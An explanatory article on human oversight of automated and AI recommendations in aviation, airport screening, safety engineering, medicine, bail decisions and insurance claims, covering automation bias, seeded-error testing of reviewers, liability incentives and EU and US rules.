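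Radar can't show why pilots don't follow advisories. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises an earlier survey of 3,800 pilots, who had not followed 15% of advisories. The main reason, at 45%, was that they could see the other aircraft. These pilots resemble the experts who find too many exceptions to a formula. Seeing the other aircraft feels like having information the system lacks, but it is often too unreliable to justify an override. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has warned that crews could read some aircraft manuals as permission to disregard an advisory when they can see the traffic.

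Manufacturers have responded by making advisories easier to follow. Airbus, for example, offers autopilot and flight-display functions that help crews fly them accurately. Some crews receive no advisory because TCAS is in the wrong mode. In a 14-day sample, Michalski and Drozdowski found that TCAS was in this mode on 0.6% of airline flights, and they think pilots had selected it by mistake in most cases.

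Few medical recommendations meet aviation's conditions for compulsory acceptance. Doctors usually have time to check them, and often nobody has tested the AI locally. A surgeon also can't undo an operation, whereas an aircraft returns to its assigned height after a TCAS manoeuvre.

Hospitals can still copy the practice of deciding in advance whose instruction has priority. Suppose a monitoring system recommends stopping an infusion, while a doctor on the phone, who hasn't seen the latest readings, tells the nurse to continue. The nurse shouldn't have to decide at the bedside which instruction to follow. If the hospital decides that staff must stop the infusion first and discuss it afterwards, it should measure whether they do, allowing for normal response time.

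### Fictitious threats in real bags

An airport screener looks at X-ray images of bags and decides which ones need a search. Many scanners mark suspicious areas automatically, so the screener has to judge those marks and look for threats the scanner missed. Almost every bag is harmless. If one bag in a million contained a bomb, a screener who checked 100,000 bags a year would see one about every ten years, which is too rarely for the airport to judge the screener's performance from real bombs.

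Threat image projection solves this problem with seeded errors, which are known wrong items placed in a queue to test the reviewer. The software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag, or displays a stored image of a whole bag that contains one. A message then tells the screener that the threat was fake if they flagged it, or that they missed it if they cleared the bag. The screener then checks the real bag as usual.

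The airport can calculate two rates from the results:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{projected threats flagged}}{\text{projected threats shown}}$$

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{harmless bags flagged}}{\text{harmless bags shown}}$$

Suppose that in one month a screener flags 85 of 100 projected threats and 250 of 5,000 harmless bags, a detection rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 5%. A colleague flags 95 of 100 threats but also 1,000 of 5,000 harmless bags, a false alarm rate of 20%. The first screener scores 2.7 and the colleague 2.5 on $d'$, a measure from signal detection theory of how well someone tells threats from harmless objects. The colleague detects more threats because they flag bags more readily, not because they are better at telling the two apart. Whether the ten extra detections justify 750 extra searches depends on how much harm a missed threat would do.

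The tests may also improve the screening itself. In laboratory experiments on visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Projected threats make targets more common, and immediate feedback gives screeners a reason not to become complacent.

### Why the override rate is not enough

The same approach can show what a reviewer's rate of overriding the AI doesn't. In this invented example, two doctors each review 1,000 AI recommendations, each a choice between two answers, and 100 of the recommendations are wrong.

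| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 900 | 20 | 90 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Right decisions, out of 1,000 | 960 | 820 |

Both doctors override 10% of recommendations, which is also how often the AI is wrong. Doctor A prevents 60 mistakes, while Doctor B overrides at random and makes 80 more mistakes than the AI would alone. A manager who saw only the 10% rates might praise both doctors.

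The hospital can't fill in this table from ordinary records, because it doesn't yet know which recommendations are wrong. If it seeded 50 errors of similar difficulty into each doctor's queue, Doctor A would catch about 40 and Doctor B about 5. The hospital also needs to know how often each doctor rejects correct recommendations, since a doctor who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors.

That is easier to measure at an airport, where staff can search a flagged bag in minutes. Doctors often never learn the outcome, so a hospital should also seed correct recommendations from past cases with a confirmed diagnosis.

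Seeding is also more dangerous in a hospital, because a seeded overdose could hurt a patient if it reached the pharmacy, while a picture of a gun can't hurt anyone. The software has to cancel the test item as soon as the doctor responds, before anyone can act on it, and the hospital should try this on fictitious patients first. The tests take little time. If 2% of the items are tests and each takes two minutes, a doctor who reviews 100 items a day spends four minutes on them.

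The results depend on the quality of the seeded items. Screeners can learn to recognise a small library of threat images, and doctors could learn to spot crude mistakes such as a dose a hundred times too high. A hospital would do better to reuse errors that its audits have found in the AI's real output, with the patient details changed. Even then, a high score shows only that a doctor can catch known kinds of error, and the AI may start making new kinds.

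### Safety analyses drafted by AI

Engineers write long safety documents before a dangerous system goes into use. A hazard analysis lists the ways the system could cause harm, with their causes and safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. A language model can draft either one quickly, but the engineer who approves the draft has a different task from a pilot or a screener, because nobody has a complete list of the right answers.

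Suppose a model drafts a hazard analysis for a pump that delivers drugs into a vein. The analysis correctly lists 40 hazards, such as a blocked tube or a flat battery, but leaves out the possibility that the pump restarts with the previous patient's dose after a battery change. An engineer could check all 40 entries and never think of that hazard. Most of the physicians in Biro's experiment missed a similar omission, the child's diabetic ketoacidosis. Engineers are used to searching for hazards and may do better, but a hospital or manufacturer shouldn't assume they will.

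Engineers can look for gaps by going through the system's functions instead of the draft's rows. For each command the pump can receive, they ask what would happen if it didn't arrive, arrived when it shouldn't, came too early or too late, or lasted too long or not long enough. With 12 commands and these four questions, they have 48 boxes to fill, and they need to give a reason for any they leave empty. The restart hazard would appear under "start", as a command that arrives when it shouldn't.

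Engineers can also write their own list before reading the draft. The overlap between the two lists then gives a rough estimate of how many hazards exist:

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{\text{hazards on AI's list} \times \text{hazards on engineers' list}}{\text{hazards on both lists}}$$

If the AI lists 40 hazards, the engineers list 30 and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together they have found 46, so about four are probably still missing.

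This works only if the lists are independent. If the engineers had read the AI's draft first, 29 of their 30 hazards might have matched it. The estimate would then be about 41 hazards, the same number as on the two lists combined. The analysis would look complete because the engineers had copied the AI's view of the problem. Even separate lists will give too low an estimate if people and AI overlook the same obscure hazards. The estimate is therefore better used as a warning that more work is needed than as proof that the work is finished. Accident reports and the experience of people who use the equipment can reveal hazards that both lists missed.

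### Independent assessment and hold points

In high-risk engineering, an independent assessor often checks an analysis after the team responsible has written and approved it. The assessor, who did not do the work and does not report to the manager responsible for the deadline, examines whether the evidence supports the conclusion. When assessing a pump, for example, they might pick one hazard, find the safeguard against it, and ask for the test that shows the safeguard works. Engineering standards commonly require more independence as the possible harm increases. The assessor may need to be a different person, then someone from another department, then someone from another organisation.

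An assessor who relies on the same AI as the engineer is less independent, even if their roles are formally separate. Suppose the engineer and the assessor each miss 40% of the hazards absent from an AI's draft. If their misses are independent, 16% of these hazards will be missed by both. If they both ask the same model what is missing, and their misses then have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 28%. The assessor should therefore form a view before seeing the AI's draft or the engineer's comments on it.

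A hold point is a stage where work stops until a named person or body records its approval. It differs from a witness point, where an inspector may attend but work can continue if nobody comes. Builders might have a hold point before they pour concrete over steel reinforcement, because an inspector can't see a mistake in the steel afterwards. The best place for a hold point is just before a step that would hide an error or make it hard to reverse.

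Hospitals can use hold points for AI recommendations. For example, software could prevent an AI-drafted chemotherapy plan from reaching the pharmacy until a specialist has approved it. If nobody answers, the plan should stay on hold and the software should alert another specialist. Too many hold points would create a queue of routine approvals, and busy specialists might start signing without reading. In an emergency, a hold point could do more harm than the error it was meant to catch. For example, two aircraft could collide while their pilots waited for approval to follow TCAS instructions.

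Approval should apply only to the version the reviewer saw. This matters particularly with language models, because when an engineer asks the model to add one hazard, it may also reword or drop others. The software should show every change since the last approval, and work should stay on hold until someone has reviewed those changes.

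## Who is responsible for the decision, and how does that sway reviewers?

A specialist who approves an AI-drafted chemotherapy plan signs it, but if the plan harms the patient, they can at least say that the AI recommended it. A specialist who wrongly rejects the plan has no such excuse, and the software's log will include the advice they overrode. When following the AI is easier to defend than departing from it, reviewers have a reason to accept recommendations that their own evidence contradicts.

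Anchoring and automation bias distort a reviewer's judgement, but this incentive can sway even a reviewer who has judged the case well. Training doctors to spot errors won't help those who spot an error but are afraid to act on it.

### The extra cost of being wrong alone

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a model of this incentive. Preferences are recommendation-dependent if a recommendation changes what reviewers want as well as what they believe. Applied to a doctor deciding on a biopsy, the model works like this:

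1. The AI recommends a biopsy or advises against one, using some information that the doctor doesn't have.
2. The doctor combines the recommendation with their own private information and estimates the probability of cancer, $p$.
3. The doctor weighs the cost of a needless biopsy ($C_{FP}$) against the cost of a missed cancer ($C_{FN}$).
4. The doctor adds a personal cost, $\Delta$, to any mistake made against the AI's advice. This could be a lawsuit, an audit or simply regret.

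If the AI recommends a biopsy, the doctor will then order one whenever

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN} + \Delta}$$

Suppose again that a missed cancer does 4 units of harm and a needless biopsy does 1. A doctor who isn't afraid to override the AI then orders a biopsy if the risk is above 20%. If missing a cancer that the AI flagged does a further 5 units of harm to the doctor, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. Patients whose risk is between 10% and 20% then have biopsies that the doctor believes will do them more harm than good.

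Penalties can also lead doctors to do too few biopsies. If the AI advises against a biopsy, and managers penalise doctors 1 unit for each needless biopsy done against its advice, the threshold rises to (1 + 1) / (1 + 4 + 1), or 33%. Patients with a 25% risk then go without a biopsy they should have had.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger $\Delta$ never makes reviewers follow recommendations less often and never improves decisions. In some settings, giving any recommendation is worse than giving none. But the damage can be small. In their simplest example, the doctor and the AI each have an independent score between 0 and 1, and the patient is ill if the two add up to at least 1. The AI recommends the cautious option when its own score is above 0.5. With the biopsy costs above, the average cost per patient is 0.40 for a doctor alone, 0.20 for a fearless doctor with the AI, and 0.21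 for a fearful doctor with the AI. Fear does little harm here because the AI adds so much new information. It does more harm when cases are so uncertain that a doctor may well be wrong whatever they choose, because being wrong is safer for the doctor when they have agreed with the AI.

In the model, the AI can help by giving the feared recommendation less often, or by saying "don't know" in borderline cases so that reviewers are free to use what they know. The model assumes that people interpret "don't know" correctly, but clinicians in the abstention experiment described earlier missed more treatments when the AI gave no answer. A hospital could also reduce $\Delta$ directly by treating an override that proves wrong no more harshly than an acceptance that proves wrong, when both are well documented.

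### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

To test whether recommendations sway real decisions in this way, researchers have to separate the recommendation from the information behind it. Albright (2025) did so in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* by studying a policy change in Kentucky. Judges there could already see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be rearrested. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to require money for bail if the risk was low or moderate. The risk calculation did not change, so judges' decisions should not have changed either if they used the algorithm only for information.

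Lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 50% relative to the trend in high-risk cases. Part of that rise occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously done in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendations themselves increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, those just below the high-risk cut-off.

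A second check covered people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. The algorithm gave judges no new information about these defendants, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shifted some of the blame for mistakes, such as releasing a defendant who then commits a crime, from the judge to whoever designed the recommendation. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that judges took the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted them to do. Either way, a hospital that adds "recommend biopsy" to a risk score should expect doctors' decisions to change even if the score does not. The study doesn't show whether the judges' decisions got better or worse.

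### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrode the AI

Reviewers are right to think that overriding a correct AI will count against them, at least according to experiments with mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. They then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows how many sided with the patient's side, with figures from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

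| What the jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors sided against the radiologist more often for overriding a correct AI than for agreeing with a wrong one, by 23 percentage points for the brain bleed and 15 for the cancer. The AI's agreement did little to protect the radiologist, since the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. Its disagreement clearly hurt the radiologist in the brain bleed case.

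Every radiologist in this experiment missed something. No juror read about a patient who had needless surgery because a radiologist followed a false alarm, so the results don't show that following a wrong AI is always legally safer. They do give radiologists a reason to order another scan whenever the AI flags something. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, points out in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then face anxiety and further tests, and healthcare becomes more expensive for everyone.

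Telling jurors the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, although not always for a good reason. Jurors who learned that half of the AI's flags were false became much more forgiving of a radiologist who had dismissed one. But at that rate, a flagged patient has an even chance of a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same research group then tested whether the order of review matters to jurors. All 282 participants read that an AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed, that the radiologist saw none, and that the patient suffered irreversible brain damage after receiving a clot-dissolving drug. 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it once before the flag and again afterwards.

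This finding gives hospitals a legal reason to use human-first review, although the experiment can't show whether the order or the second look impressed jurors. The finding also shows that legal protection can differ from good care, because the patient suffered the same harm in both versions. A record of the first judgement could count against a doctor who had dropped a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, but the experiment didn't test that.

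### Following advice that departs from standard care

In treatment decisions, jurors also consider whether the doctor gave standard care. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people in the US and Germany to judge a doctor who chose a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The dose harmed her in every version of the case. The AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice.

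The 2,808 participants included 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The data are from 2023 and 2024. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the decision was. This table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
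| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Different dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Different dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

US adults rated the doctor 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose, whether the dose was standard or not. Among German physicians, the AI's support added 0.76 points to the rating of a non-standard dose. For a standard dose, it added only 0.24 points, which could be due to chance.

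Some legal scholars feared that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. Tacconelli and colleagues found no sign of this, since participants considered accepting and rejecting a non-standard recommendation about equally reasonable. Doctors face the most legal risk when they reject a recommendation that matches standard care, even if they know something about the patient that justifies it. But the differences are small, and all the average ratings are above the midpoint of the scale, so participants generally found even the lowest-rated decisions reasonable.

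These experiments all show that departing from an AI's recommendation can make a harmful decision harder to defend. They can't predict verdicts, because participants read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. Most malpractice cases also settle out of court, according to Penn State.

### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

Jurors may also blame the AI itself, which can't pay compensation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans divided the fault for accidents such as a data loss and a harmful weight-loss plan. About 36% assigned some of it to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without the AI.

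Some of the AI's share of the blame went to the user or the victim instead of the company that deployed the AI in 27% to 73% of the cases, depending on how the researchers calculated it. That range is too wide to be very useful as an estimate, and none of the accidents involved a doctor reviewing a recommendation. Still, if jurors treat a doctor as the AI's user, the doctor may take some of the blame for the software's faults. Nguyen and colleagues connect this with what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely control.

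Restricting a reviewer's choices may not shift the blame to others either. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated drone while an AI limited them to six, four, two or one of the possible actions. They did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible when they had fewer choices.

### Does responsibility make reviewers more careful?

One argument for making doctors fully responsible is that they will check more carefully. Liu and Wu tested this with 96 physicians in China in the winter of 2025–26 (*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*). The physicians each diagnosed ten written cases and could change their diagnoses after seeing GPT-5.2's. The groups differed only in what the researchers told them about responsibility.

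| What the physicians were told | Final diagnoses that were right |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about responsibility | 59% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 60% |
| Physician and AI developer share responsibility equally | 50% |
| Reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 72% |

Full responsibility made no difference to physicians' accuracy. Equal responsibility may have lowered accuracy, but that result was not statistically significant. The reminders raised accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Physicians in the equal-responsibility and reminder groups changed their diagnoses more often than the others. Since accuracy rose only in the reminder group, the reminders seem to have helped physicians choose which diagnoses to change.

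The size of the gain is uncertain because each group had only 24 physicians. A statement on a screen also carries no threat of a lawsuit, so the experiment is a weak test of real liability. Most usefully, it suggests showing the reminder when the doctor and the AI disagree, since a general warning at the start of a shift is easy to forget by then. Liu and Wu acknowledge, though, that doctors might start to ignore reminders that appear too often.

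### What EU law will require

The main European rule on reviewers is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Developers must supply these systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
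- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely.

The duty to enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias is weaker than it may sound, since even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial still showed this bias. Article 14 also lets reviewers override the AI, but it doesn't remove $\Delta$ because it doesn't protect them from the consequences of overriding.

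Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

Two signatures are a much weaker check if both people start from the AI's answer, as with an engineer and an assessor who consult the same AI. The text requires separate verification but doesn't explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first person's conclusion.

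None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Medical devices have until 2 August 2028, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Most AI medical devices count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them before sale. A Commission proposal from December 2025 could change this by regulating them mainly through device law and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

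### What US guidance requires

The US rule, by contrast, determines which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The exemption comes from a 2016 law with four criteria, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The fourth is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, in the wording of Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

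The FDA issued new guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. The agency now accepts software that offers a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. Automation bias and time pressure no longer count against software under the third criterion, which concerns whether it supports a clinician's decision. The National Law Review notes that the FDA will still consider time pressure and the level of automation when judging whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation.

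To make that review possible, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it needs, how they built and tested it, and what its limitations are. A doctor could then notice, for example, that the developers never tested the software on patients with kidney disease. The CITI Program adds that the output should point out missing or unusual data.

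The guidance applies to the software, so a doctor who never opens the explanation doesn't breach it. A malpractice court might still find that doctor at fault. Both the EU and US rules are meant to ensure that reviewers can check a recommendation, but neither measures whether they do.

### Signing insurance denials in bulk

The person who signs a decision may not have reviewed it. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that checked whether the US health insurer Cigna covered the test on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna didn't, its doctors signed the denials, often in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a patient's record.

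Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests. It also said that nobody loses care, because the patients have already had the test. But a patient may still have to pay for it. The doctors signed the denials so quickly that their review added almost nothing to the software's answer, though the denials could still have been correct, since a mismatch in codes may be obvious.

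Another dispute concerns nH Predict, an algorithm from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's estimate. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, such a target gives employees a large $\Delta$, because every override puts their performance record at risk.

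The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the algorithm to end payment for nursing-home care against the advice of the patients' own doctors. Their complaint says that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If 10,000 patients received denials, 20 would appeal and at least 18 would win. That is alarming, but those 20 probably had unusually strong cases, so we can't conclude that 90% of all the denials were wrong. We also can't assume that the 9,980 denials that patients didn't appeal were right.

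UnitedHealth replied that the tool only helps staff and families plan care, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims but let the two for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. UnitedHealth had told customers in its documents that clinical staff and physicians made these decisions. In the Cigna case in California, another federal judge dismissed some claims in March 2025 and let others proceed. Neither judge ruled on whether the reviews were genuine.

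Several states now require a clinician's decision before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary:

- In California, since January 2025, only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny, delay or change care on these grounds. An AI tool may not do so, and must take account of the individual patient's circumstances.
- Texas has barred automated systems since September 2025 from making such a denial, even in part.
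- Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

Arizona's wording comes closest to addressing the problem, because a doctor who signs a batch of denials unread has a licence but has not exercised any judgement. A regulator could check for this in an insurer's records. Suppose an algorithm recommends 10,000 denials and 5% of them are wrong. A doctor who catches half of the errors would reverse about 250 denials. If the records show no reversals and only a second or two spent reviewing each case, the regulator should have other doctors re-examine a random sample of the denials.
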